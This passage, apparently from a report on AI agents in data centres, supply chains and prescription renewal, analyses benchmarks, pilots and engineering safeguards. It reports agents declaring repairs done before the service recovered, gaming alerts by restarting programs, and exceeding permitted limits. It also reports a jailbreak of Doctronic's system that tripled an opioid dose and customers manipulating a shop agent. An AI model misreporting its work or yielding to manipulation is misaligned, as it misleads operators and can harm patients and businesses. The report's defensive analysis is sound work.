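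*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a 66.3% success rate on 86 tasks from AIOpsLab, another older benchmark, up from 41.9% for the best earlier system. Both figures count the best of five attempts, so they overstate how well an agent would do on a live system, where it has to get the repair right the first time. A small model that the team trained for the job succeeded in 42.9% of single attempts on 63 tasks it had not trained on.

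Yang and colleagues' design divides the work among three components. One plans but has no access to the system, a second runs read-only commands, and a third makes changes using only commands from an approved list. They credit this separation for the gain over the earlier system. Their comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it suggests that an operator can restrict write access this way without making the agent much less capable.

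Older benchmarks can also make agents look better than they are. Clark and colleagues report that on eight of 18 ITBench repair problems, an agent can clear the alert by repeatedly restarting programs without correcting the fault. Incident-Arena is much stricter, requiring the service to stay healthy for three minutes under continuing traffic after the agent finishes. The repair must also survive a restart or a recurrence of the trigger, stay within the permitted scope and leave protected data intact.

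Fu and colleagues, led from the company Abundant AI, ran ten recent models on 20 of these tasks, for 3,000 attempts in total. The best configuration passed 64.3%. Across all levels of reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 54%.

Agents often failed even after finding the remedy. Of the 1,638 attempts in which the agent made every change in the reference solution, 41% failed. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of work was still clearing. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing something it had already fixed. Some agents, for instance, set the number of database connections correctly and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

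Agents that made no further changes once the full fix was in place passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes, although harder tasks may explain part of the difference. For the eight models with the same five reasoning-effort settings, going from the lowest setting to the highest raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance, and more than doubled the cost per attempt.

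These results suggest a safeguard with little overhead. Once the agent reports a fix, the harness could withdraw the agent's write access and monitor the service for three minutes before closing the incident. For 100 incidents a month, this adds five hours of automated monitoring. Users would wait longer only if the repair was incomplete and the agent needed its access back.

Real incidents also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults into a running system over an hour, so that around six were active at a time, and called on the agent every two minutes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and a rule-based program with no language model did as well as any agent on this measure. Six of the 18 combinations of agent and model left users with worse service than if nobody had acted.

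This test is harsher than an ordinary on-call shift. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the test software removed it, and the team used inexpensive models. One agent fully handled none of the faults at this pace, but 16.7% in shorter runs with five faults each. Even so, operators should be wary of relying on an agent in a large outage, when many things fail together.

Evidence from live data centres is much scarcer. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, used a language model to classify studies of reliability in cloud and edge computing, most of which have nothing to do with agents. Of the 1,003 whose setting was clear from the abstract, 15.8% used production data or a production deployment. Bilal and colleagues found that hardly any of the agents researchers have evaluated had changed a live system. Operators who want to know how often an agent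 will repair their service should therefore inject faults into a copy of it, and count leftovers and collateral damage as failures.

### Cooling and power

Operators can usually reverse a bad software setting, but overheating can permanently damage a server. Cooling and power therefore need limits that do not depend on the agent. Engineers call the computers that control physical equipment operational technology. In a typical cooling system, a controller near the pumps and valves reads sensors continuously and keeps the coolant at a target temperature, called the set-point. A higher-level program only needs to choose the set-point.

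Machine learning systems controlled equipment in some data centres, notably Google's, before language-model agents existed. Those systems were numerical models that worked from sensor readings, so nobody could mislead them with a planted sentence. A language-model agent can also use manuals and maintenance tickets, but an attacker can plant instructions in them.

A language model is also too slow to be the last safeguard. Suppose a 100-kilowatt server rack has a cooling loop that holds 200 litres of water, and a stuck valve stops the loop from releasing its heat. The water warms by one degree Celsius about every 8.4 seconds, or ten degrees in 84 seconds. An agent that needs 20 seconds per turn can complete only four turns in that time.

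Fast protection has to come from an interlock, a local device that cuts power or starts backup cooling when the temperature crosses a fixed limit. The agent should have no connection that would let it change that limit or disable the device. The interlock also needs its own sensor, so that false telemetry can't affect both it and the agent. Similarly, an agent might suggest when to charge batteries or move computing work, but circuit breakers must operate independently of it.

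The local controller should also reject any set-point outside a safe range and any change that is too fast. These limits can waste energy. Suppose cooling draws 2 megawatts, each degree of warmer coolant saves 2% of that, and the safe range ends two degrees below the most efficient temperature. The site then uses about 80 kilowatts more than it would at the most efficient temperature. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra energy costs about $56,000 a year, which is a small expense if the margin prevents even one serious outage.

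In *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents on a simulated liquid-cooled data hall and a small simulated power grid. The 240 tasks ranged from reporting a current reading to choosing an intervention. The harness offered five levels of access. The lowest gave the agent only the task description, and the next four added in turn manuals, sensor data, the system's layout and physics, and a simulator for trying out actions.

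On held-out cooling tasks, the agent's accuracy was 0.652 with full access from the start. Accuracy rose to 0.715 when the agent started with a level of access matched to the type of task and got full access only after failing a self-check. The second try may account for part of the gain. On the power grid, full access gave the best accuracy. Restricting what an agent can see may therefore reduce accuracy in one system but not in another, so an operator has to measure the effect in each.

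The five levels control what the agent can learn and calculate, so they don't replace limits on what it may change. An accuracy of 0.715 is far too low for an agent to change set-points unattended, but the agent could still suggest changes to an engineer.

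## Ordering, negotiating and shipping in supply chains

A fault in a data centre usually stays within one operator's systems, but a purchasing mistake can spread to other companies. If an agent orders too much, its supplier may respond to the extra demand by producing or buying too much as well.

### Which decisions companies delegate

Companies let agents make some or all of five decisions: forecasting demand, reordering stock, choosing suppliers, negotiating terms and booking freight. *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket chains, divides this work among several agents. The ordering agent considers each supplier's prices, reliability and lead time (the wait between order and delivery), then drafts a purchase order. It sends the draft to a person for approval and, at the same time, to a second agent that contacts the supplier. The second agent should wait for the person's answer, because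 otherwise the supplier may receive an order that nobody has read.

Most accounts of live use come from vendors, consultancies and the trade press. Blake (2026), in *Agentic AI Cuts Supply Chain Costs at Microsoft and Dow*, reports that Microsoft uses more than 25 agents in its own supply chain to look for freight errors and try to prevent shortages, and that Dow uses agents to work on freight invoices. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts. But in a survey cited in AlixPartners' *The Future Of Procurement* (2026), only about 5% of organisations had fully deployed AI across procurement, while 60% were planning or piloting it.

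The most detailed figures come from SourceDay (2026), which sells software that handles suppliers' proposed changes to existing orders, such as a new delivery date. The software identified 597,000 changes it could safely resolve alone, and customers let it resolve 52,000 (about 9%). Typical changes were delays of less than a week, price cuts and small price rises within a limit the customer had set. Automation resolved them about 30 hours faster. SourceDay gives no error rate, so it's hard to tell whether customers were too cautious about the other 91%.

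### The bullwhip effect

In *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, Bray and Mendelson (2012) say that a company "bullwhips" if its purchases from suppliers vary more than its sales to customers. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term when they noticed that shops sold nappies at a fairly constant rate but ordered them in widely varying amounts.

Forecasting alone can cause these swings. Suppose a retailer has sold 100 units a week for months, and its lead time is two weeks. Each week it forecasts demand by averaging the last five weeks' sales, sets a stock target of two weeks' forecast demand, and orders enough to reach the target, counting goods already on the way. Sales then rise to 110 a week and stay there. In the first week, the average rises by 2 and the target by 4, so the retailer orders 110 units to replace what it sold and 4 more to reach the new target. It orders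 114 units a week for five weeks, until the average reaches 110.

The wholesaler sees only an order for 114. If it follows the same rule, it orders about 120, and its own supplier orders about 127. Customers bought 10% more, but orders three stages up the chain rose by 27%.

In general, with lead time L and an average over p periods, each order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest demand minus L/p times the demand p periods earlier. If demand in each period is independent, the two terms vary separately, and the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)². Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, showed that this is a lower bound when the company also holds safety stock based on its forecast errors:

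Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With L = 2 and p = 5, the bound is 2.12 for one stage. If three such stages don't share demand data, each multiplies the variance it receives by 2.12, for a total of about 9.5. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, also covers the case in which every stage sees what customers buy. The lead times then add up to 6, and the same formula gives 6.28. Sharing data therefore removes only about a third of the variance.

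Averaging over ten periods cuts the figure to 1.48 for one stage and about 3.2 for three stages without shared data. But the forecast then takes ten weeks to catch up with a lasting change, so the retailer is more likely to run short if sales rise. A retailer that never changes its target reorders exactly what it sold, so it adds no variance, but its stock won't keep pace with growing demand.

These results assume that companies can return surplus stock for free, although Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption makes little difference. They also list causes of the swings other than forecasting. For example, buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need, because suppliers often ration goods according to order size. An agent that reacts to every rumour of a shortage could make the swings worse.

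### Agents in the beer game

The beer game is a classroom simulation of the bullwhip effect. Each week, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each decide how much to order. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill on time. Shipments take about two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents. They ran 30 games of 25 weeks for each set-up and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. Without special preparation, agents using GPT-5 mini had total costs 33% lower than the students', and agents using Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% lower. With shared information and spending limits, the best agents' costs were 80% lower. These percentages are rough,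 because the first two imply different average costs for the students, about 5,900 and 6,900.

Results also varied widely between identical games:

| Model | Average cost | Worst game | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

On average, GPT-5 mini had lower costs than student teams, but in its worst game it did worse than an average student team.

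Much of the variation comes from the agents themselves. When Long and colleagues held customer demand at four units a week, orders still differed between games, and the differences grew over time and were larger further up the chain. Under the forecasting rule above, constant demand would produce constant orders.

Taking a majority vote among 10 or 100 answers for each order did not help, because an agent that overlooks goods already on the way tends to make the same mistake in every answer. Telling all agents what customers bought that week cut costs by about 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen, but newer models did worse when they also got five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility. Sharing inventory data helped little and often increased the swings in orders. By contrast, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which sharing inventory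 data reduced the bullwhip effect among human players.

Training Qwen on simulated games with feedback on costs helped much more, cutting its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of its worst game from 2,847 to 1,353. This worked only when the four players shared one model trained on their combined experience. When each player had a separate model trained on its own costs, the chain did worse than with the untrained model. A company that runs its own warehouses and shops could train agents together, but independent companies would have to share information about their costs to do so.

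### Agents compared with reordering formulas

Beating students is a weak test, because companies already have formulas for reordering. A basic one is the base-stock rule, under which a company orders enough each period to bring its stock back to a fixed target.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) compared the base-stock rule with four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Each model acted as the purchasing manager of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks and had to infer hidden problems that affected costs, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, from weekly reports. The models detected 84% to 88% of the problems, typically within a week, but two of the four still ended with higher costs than the base-stock rule, which ignores the reports.

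Those two models ran out of stock least often in weeks when they had correctly identified a problem, which suggests that they overpaid for protection. In the simulation, air freight costs $15 a unit, sea freight $4 and a missed sale $20. Flying in a unit that would otherwise come by sea therefore costs an extra $11. Even when an agent is right that a port is congested, this saves money only if the company would otherwise lose the sale more than 55% of the time.

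The comparison is demanding because Deb and Krishnan chose cases with frequent, overlapping problems. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports a better result for agents on a different test, which scores performance on inventory problems (higher is better). A base-stock rule with a cap on each order scored 0.445. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.495 when it chose orders directly and 0.538 when it revised the rule's recommendations. GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 either way.

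An agent is also easier to supervise when it revises an order recommended by a formula. The harness can accept any revision within, say, 20% of the recommendation and send larger ones to a buyer. The buyer then has to explain only why this week is unusual, instead of checking the whole order.

### Running a shop for months

Mistakes can accumulate when an agent manages stock for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this by having agents run a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but the agents' performance often got worse over long runs. Deb and Krishnan note that the limit on how much text the agents could hold in memory did not explain the decline.

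In Project Vend, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing stock and setting prices. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the agent lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

The second phase used newer models and better tools, including software for keeping customer records, and added shops in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But The Decoder reports that customers could still manipulate the agent and that legal problems remained. Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

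In the newest long test, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent runs 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a shared warehouse. It pays 35 yuan each time staff visit a machine. The researchers based demand for each product on a real company's sales records, but had to assume how customers respond to prices.

All 15 runs, three for each of five models, made money. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan, but the other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, well below the 211,000 earned by a program that followed standard inventory rules. Kimi K3, the weakest model, was also the least consistent, with a standard deviation of 46% of its average.

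In the logs, agents lost track of stock. In one run, Kimi K3 read that the warehouse held 4,701 units in total and planned 49 deliveries to machines. All 49 failed because there was too little stock of the planned products. In another run, it ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although the warehouse already held 2,158. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units to each of four machines when only three units were left. It corrected the plan, then made the same mistake five days later.

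Agents also handled prices and visits badly. Even GPT-6.1 Sol set prices that earned about 30 yuan less in expected gross profit per machine per day than prices found by a search program, or roughly 109,000 yuan less over the whole run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sent staff back to one machine after a day to add four units, though the machine had earned 5 yuan since the last visit. Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, wasted very little stock, but a quarter of its machines were empty on an average day.

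The agents didn't clearly improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, though Shi and colleagues caution that conditions in the simulation had also changed by then.

### Suppliers and customers who exploit an agent

An attractive offer or a persistent argument can be enough to manipulate an agent, as the tungsten cube case showed, so a supplier may not need prompt injection.

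*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as managers of online shops for a simulated year. The agents bargained with suppliers, about a quarter of whom turned fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning 100,000 yuan into 1.43 million, but came 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but made only a middling profit. An operator who looks only at profit could therefore choose an agent that dishonest suppliers can easily cheat.

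The agents also learned little about bargaining. Across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on.

Sellers can also exploit agents that choose too quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, agents bought services from competing businesses. Every model strongly favoured the first offer. Some chose it every time, and even the model that compared offers most chose the first in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. In such a market, a seller may gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

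A harness can counter this by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together in random order. Suppose three suppliers quote prices spread evenly at random between $9 and $11 a unit. The first quote averages $10 and the lowest averages $9.50, so waiting for all three saves an average of $500 on an order of 1,000 units. That is well worth a few hours' delay on a routine order, but probably not when a production line is about to stop.

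### Limits on orders, prices and suppliers

A spending limit lowered agents' costs in the beer game and made their results more consistent. Average costs fell by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Long and colleagues report two figures for Qwen, 3% and 22%. In the test that gave 22%, the limit also reduced the cost of the worst game by 45%. But they set that limit at twice the total customer demand, which a real company wouldn't know in advance.

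Caps are also good practice when no AI agents are involved. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) lists the capped base-stock rule among common inventory policies, and *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) says several recent papers describe it as the state of the art.

The cost of a cap depends mainly on how quickly someone can raise it. Suppose a warehouse normally orders 840 units a week and the harness caps orders at 1,260. If the agent adds a zero and orders 8,400, the cap blocks the extra 7,140 units. But if demand doubles to 1,680 a week, the warehouse falls 420 units short each week. At a profit of $5 a unit, it loses $2,100 a week, or $300 if a buyer raises the cap within a day. The harness should therefore alert a buyer whenever it blocks an order.

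The harness needs a limit on total stock, including goods on the way, because an order cap would not have stopped Kimi K3 from buying 80 units of a product it couldn't sell. The limit could be 60 days of recent sales. A buyer has to set the limits for new products by hand because they have no recent sales.

The harness must enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore or misread a request in its instructions. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions for the first shop, which told the agent how much stock the machine could hold and asked it not to order far more.

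A price band limits the agent to prices within a set range. If the contract price is $10 and the band is 5%, the agent can pay up to $10.50. The harness should measure the band from the contract price. If it measures from the last price paid, a supplier can raise its price by 4% a week, pass every check, and be charging 48% more after ten weeks.

A price band can also block a sensible purchase. If a shortage pushes the price to $11.50, buying 500 units costs $750 more than under the contract, which is cheap if the alternative is stopping a production line. The agent should be able to pass such an offer to a buyer before the offer expires. For sales, a minimum price equal to the purchase cost would have prevented heavy losses on the tungsten cubes. But a shop would need an exception for food close to its expiry date, which is better sold at a loss than thrown away.

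Approved-supplier lists protect against fraud by restricting whom the agent can buy from. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes an agent that is about to contact an unlisted supplier after a manipulated request, but checks the company's rules and chooses a listed supplier instead. In another case, it sends a $45,000 order to a manager because it exceeds a $10,000 threshold. The agent applies the rules through its own reasoning in both cases, so a hijacked agent might bypass them. A purchasing system that rejects unlisted suppliers doesn't have this weakness.

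An agent restricted to a list of approved suppliers can't use a cheaper newcomer, or replace a listed supplier that fails with an unlisted one, until someone has vetted the new supplier. If vetting costs $500 and a quarter of new suppliers would take payment and deliver nothing, as a crude reading of E-Commerce Bench might suggest, vetting pays for any order above $2,000. If only one in 100 would, it pays only for orders above $50,000. For goods it can't do without, a company can vet a second supplier in advance.

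None of these limits corrects a wrong stock count. In the earlier example of the unscanned pallet, the unnecessary order for 360 units could be within the cap and price band and go to an approved supplier. Counting the stock on the shelves, or weighing it with a sensor, would catch the mistake, but a second query to the same database would return the same wrong count.

Counting stock before an expensive rush order is often worthwhile, though counting everything before every order would take too long. If the second supplier charges $1 more per unit, the unnecessary order wastes at least $360. A 15-minute count at $30 an hour costs $7.50, so it saves money on average if more than about one rush order in 48 results from a wrong record. When delivery takes four days, the delay hardly matters unless it makes the agent miss that day's order deadline.

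## Records, orders and prescriptions in healthcare

A healthcare agent's mistakes can injure patients, while those of a purchasing agent mostly cost money. Delayed appointments and refills also harm patients, so an operator has to weigh the mistakes an agent will make against the delays it will prevent.

### From looking up records to changing treatment

The tasks below run roughly from the least to the most dangerous.

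| Task | What a typical mistake does | Write access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving records | Misinforms the clinician or agent who acts next | Not needed |
| Scheduling and billing | Wastes a visit or produces a wrong bill | Routine for appointments |
| Drafting messages | Misleads a patient if staff send the draft unread | Usually none, because staff send the message |
| Preparing orders | Leads to a wrong test or drug if a clinician signs without noticing | Usually none, because a clinician signs |
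| Renewing prescriptions | Continues a drug the patient should have stopped | Pilots, with physicians still approving each renewal |
| Changing treatment | Starts the wrong drug or dose | A small Utah pilot for acne |

The evidence for letting agents change appointments is mostly usage counts, such as the thousands of visits that Ochsner's patients have rescheduled. That may be enough for a task whose mistakes staff can correct by phone. For messages and orders, the operator relies on a clinician to catch errors in drafts. Holland & Knight report that in one of Utah's October pilots, for example, software from Expect Fitness assigns a diagnosis code from a patient's questionnaire and drafts an exercise plan for pelvic-floor problems, which a physical therapist reviews in the initial phase.

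The ranking has exceptions, because harm also depends on the particular drug or appointment. An agent that postpones a biopsy by two months could cause far more harm than one that renews a prescription for an unnecessary vitamin.

### How agents get records and orders wrong

A search for a common name may return several patients, and the agent can pick the wrong one and write an otherwise sensible order for that patient. The harness can prevent this by fixing the patient's record number at the start and rejecting any call that contains a different one. That would also block some legitimate work, such as looking up the record of a newborn's mother.

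Agents also act on medication lists that are out of date. Many services rely on Surescripts, a network that shares prescription data between pharmacies and clinics. In its May memorandum on the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed but not the clinical reasoning. If a hospital stopped a drug last week because of a side effect, the prescription may still look active. The dispensing record also lacks laboratory results, blood pressure readings and diagnoses that the patient may not mention, such as kidney disease or a recent pregnancy.

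Agents can also misread units and dates. Suppose a child weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. The right dose is 300 milligrams, but an agent that reads the weight as 44 kilograms will order 660. In a US record, 03/11/2026 means 11 March, and an agent that reads it as 3 November could treat an eight-month-old kidney test as new. The harness can convert weights and dates to one format before passing them to the model, as long as the record states the unit.

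An agent may also leave an action undone. It might renew a blood thinner but never submit the order for the blood test that should go with it, or report a prescription as sent when the pharmacy's system rejected it. Unless the harness checks for the pharmacy's confirmation, the patient may not discover the failure until the tablets run out.

### Utah's renewal pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out procedures for several of these mistakes in Doctronic's pilot. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it must pass the case to a physician.

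Otherwise, the agent runs its clinical checks, which also cover recent laboratory tests, and decides whether to renew the prescription. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

In the pilot, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

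Published accounts differ on these terms. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes advance review of 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would mean 2,250 across the agreement's nine classes. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

The difference matters because 250 patients is a small sample for 192 drugs, an average of about 1.3 patients per drug. By the rule of three, even finding no faulty renewals among those 250 would show only that the fault rate is probably below 1.2%. Checking another 1,000 patients without finding a fault would lower that limit to 0.24%, but any faulty renewals would already have gone out by then. The agreement includes how often physicians agree with the agent among its benchmarks, but sets no pass mark.

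The results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" at most, according to a status report by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

However, TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered. If that information didn't show that a hospital had stopped the drug, the reviewer might miss this too and agree with a mistaken renewal. Some reviewers did ask for more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results. Reviewers may also approve a renewal too readily because the agent has already recommended it, a tendency called automation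 bias.

A more informative test would give a second physician the patient's full record and hide the agent's recommendation. Reviewing 250 patients at ten minutes each would take about 42 hours. This would still measure only agreement between clinicians, so the state would also have to find out what happened to the patients. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

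Doctronic's earlier evidence came from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, a different task from renewing prescriptions. The company's AI and the clinicians chose matching treatment plans in 99.2% of cases but the same leading diagnosis in only 81%. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors, and the agreement includes the figures as part of the company's own proposal. The figures are of little use for judging renewals, where the main danger may be that the patient's health has changed since the original prescription.

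### Objections from physicians and a security test

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and argued that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused, and the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a physician was already reviewing every renewal. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

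The patient's usual doctor may not know about a renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although it sends the renewal to Surescripts, where connected record systems can find it. An automatic message to the original prescriber would cost almost nothing to send. Doctors would have to spend time reading it, but they might know of a reason to stop the drug.

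Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Mindgard got Doctronic's system to triple a patient's dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and repeat conspiracy theories about vaccines. They used fairly simple jailbreaks, which are messages that get a model to ignore its rules. The researchers said the flaws persisted after they alerted Doctronic in January. Mindgard sells tools for finding such weaknesses, as MedCity News (2026) points out, so it has a commercial interest in publicising them.

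The test showed that a user could manipulate the model's answers, but not that a pharmacy would have received the altered prescription. The pilot excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. The state says that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that "hard stops" prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. In Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle responded to the board's criticism by citing the "defined safeguards" and physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase.

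That defence weakens in the second phase, when a physician reads the conversation only after the prescription has gone out. The hard stops do not cover a drug that is on the approved list but wrong for the patient. A patient who wants to stay on such a drug may be able to do so by lying about side effects. A physician may also believe the lie, but is more likely to notice it if they can examine the patient or see a recent blood test.

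### Ten mistakes a day

Suppose a larger service handles 2,000 renewals a day with 99.5% accuracy, and so makes ten mistakes. If pharmacists catch 70% of them, three a day reach patients, or about 1,100 a year. If every renewal is equally risky, a patient who renews one drug every 90 days has about a 0.6% chance of receiving a wrong renewal in a year.

The risk is probably much higher for some patients. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 renewals are for people with complex needs, such as those who have kidney disease and take several interacting drugs, and eight of the ten mistakes fall in this group. Pharmacists may also catch fewer of these mistakes, because spotting them can require hospital notes or laboratory results that the pharmacy doesn't have. If pharmacists catch 40% of these eight and 70% of the other two, an average of 5.4 mistakes reach patients each day instead of three.

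Of those 5.4 errors, 4.8 reach the patients with complex conditions. Each of their renewals has a 2.4% chance of being wrong, so a patient with four renewals a year has about a 9% chance of at least one error. The agent's overall accuracy is still 99.5%, so an operator who monitors only that figure would miss the problem.

As with unusual purchasing contracts, the harness can send these cases to a person if it can recognise them. Spending five minutes on each of the 200 renewals would take physicians about 17 hours a day between them. If physicians catch three-quarters of the eight mistakes and pharmacists catch 40% of the rest, the number reaching patients falls from 5.4 to 1.8. Reviewing 200 renewals chosen at random would take just as long but catch less than one mistake a day on average.

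The assumed accuracy may be too high. In Utah, about 3% of the renewals that the agent recommended got no endorsement from either of two physicians. At 2,000 renewals a day, that would be about 60 a day, though these are not necessarily all mistakes, since a physician may have withheld endorsement because they wanted more information.

### Weighing safeguards against delay

Holding every renewal for a physician's signature is the most thorough of the common safeguards, and the most expensive. At two minutes each, 2,000 renewals a day take about 67 hours, enough work for eight or nine physicians. If the wait averages a day and 5% of patients have already run out of tablets, 100 patients miss a day's treatment. If mistakes are spread evenly and physicians catch three-quarters of them, the number reaching patients falls from three a day to 0.75.

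The signature therefore prevents 2.25 mistakes but causes 100 missed days, or about 44 missed days per mistake prevented. It is probably worthwhile for a cholesterol drug, because a missed day hardly matters. Its value is less clear for the blood thinner apixaban, because a wrong renewal can cause bleeding but a missed day can leave the patient less protected against a stroke.

Operators can sometimes avoid this choice. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense emergency refills without the prescriber's authorisation if the drug is non-controlled and on file. They can supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites this rule as a precedent for renewing drugs with limited information. But the rule weakens the case for unattended renewal, because a patient who can get an emergency refill has the drug while a physician reviews the request.

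Missed medication does great harm, but it's hard to say how much of it an agent could prevent. The memorandum cites estimates of 125,000 deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending a year in the United States. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Applied to deaths, that would be around 37,500 a year, but he includes patients who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal wouldn't lower the price. The case for using an agent is strongest for people without a regular doctor, who in Utah may wait weeks or months for a first appointment.

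A dose check outside the model takes far less time than a signature. The usual version rejects any dose outside a drug's normal range, which would catch many mistakes with units but not every altered dose. For example, tripling 50 milligrams of the antidepressant sertraline gives 150, which is within the normal range for adults. Because a renewal agent has no authority to change a dose, the harness can apply a stricter check that requires the new prescription to match the last one exactly. Patients whose doctors have recently changed the dose would then have to wait for a physician. Neither check would detect that a patient's kidneys no longer tolerate the old dose.

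Excluding whole classes of drugs deals with some of these cases. Besides controlled substances, Doctronic's list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is incomplete, because the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which kidney tests are relevant according to the same memorandum, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic for which the office proposed mandatory blood tests.

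Excluding a drug delays patients who take it, including many who would be safe. Pavelle says the company hopes to add some injectables for diabetes once the system has proved safe. An operator could instead keep a drug on the list and exclude only patients with a condition that makes it risky. Metformin might then remain available to most patients, while anyone with kidney disease would see a physician. But the agent would need to know who has kidney disease, which a dispensing record doesn't show.

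Requiring the full record would provide that information but reduce access. According to the memorandum, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If users resemble the general population, about 440 of the 2,000 daily requests would come from people who may have no such record to retrieve. The strictest option in the memorandum would have offered them a free video appointment instead, but some would have declined. The office recommended a softer rule under which Doctronic encourages patients to share their records or see a physician, and asks for a reason if they refuse.

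The office argued that a strict requirement would add little safety because the list already excluded the drugs most sensitive to recent test results. That argument is hard to reconcile with the extra conditions in the same memorandum. The office proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it proposed a first refill of only 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file. It also proposed regular physician visits for long-term users of prednisone, a steroid.

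These conditions come with simple escalation rules. Before renewing apixaban, for example, the agent would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned surgery, and would send the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. If one patient in ten answers yes, a physician who takes five minutes per case spends 50 minutes on every 100 requests. The rule is easy to audit, but it fails if a patient forgets to mention taking over-the-counter aspirin.

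When the service itself is down, patients and pharmacists also need a way to reach a physician directly.

### How regulators treat software that acts

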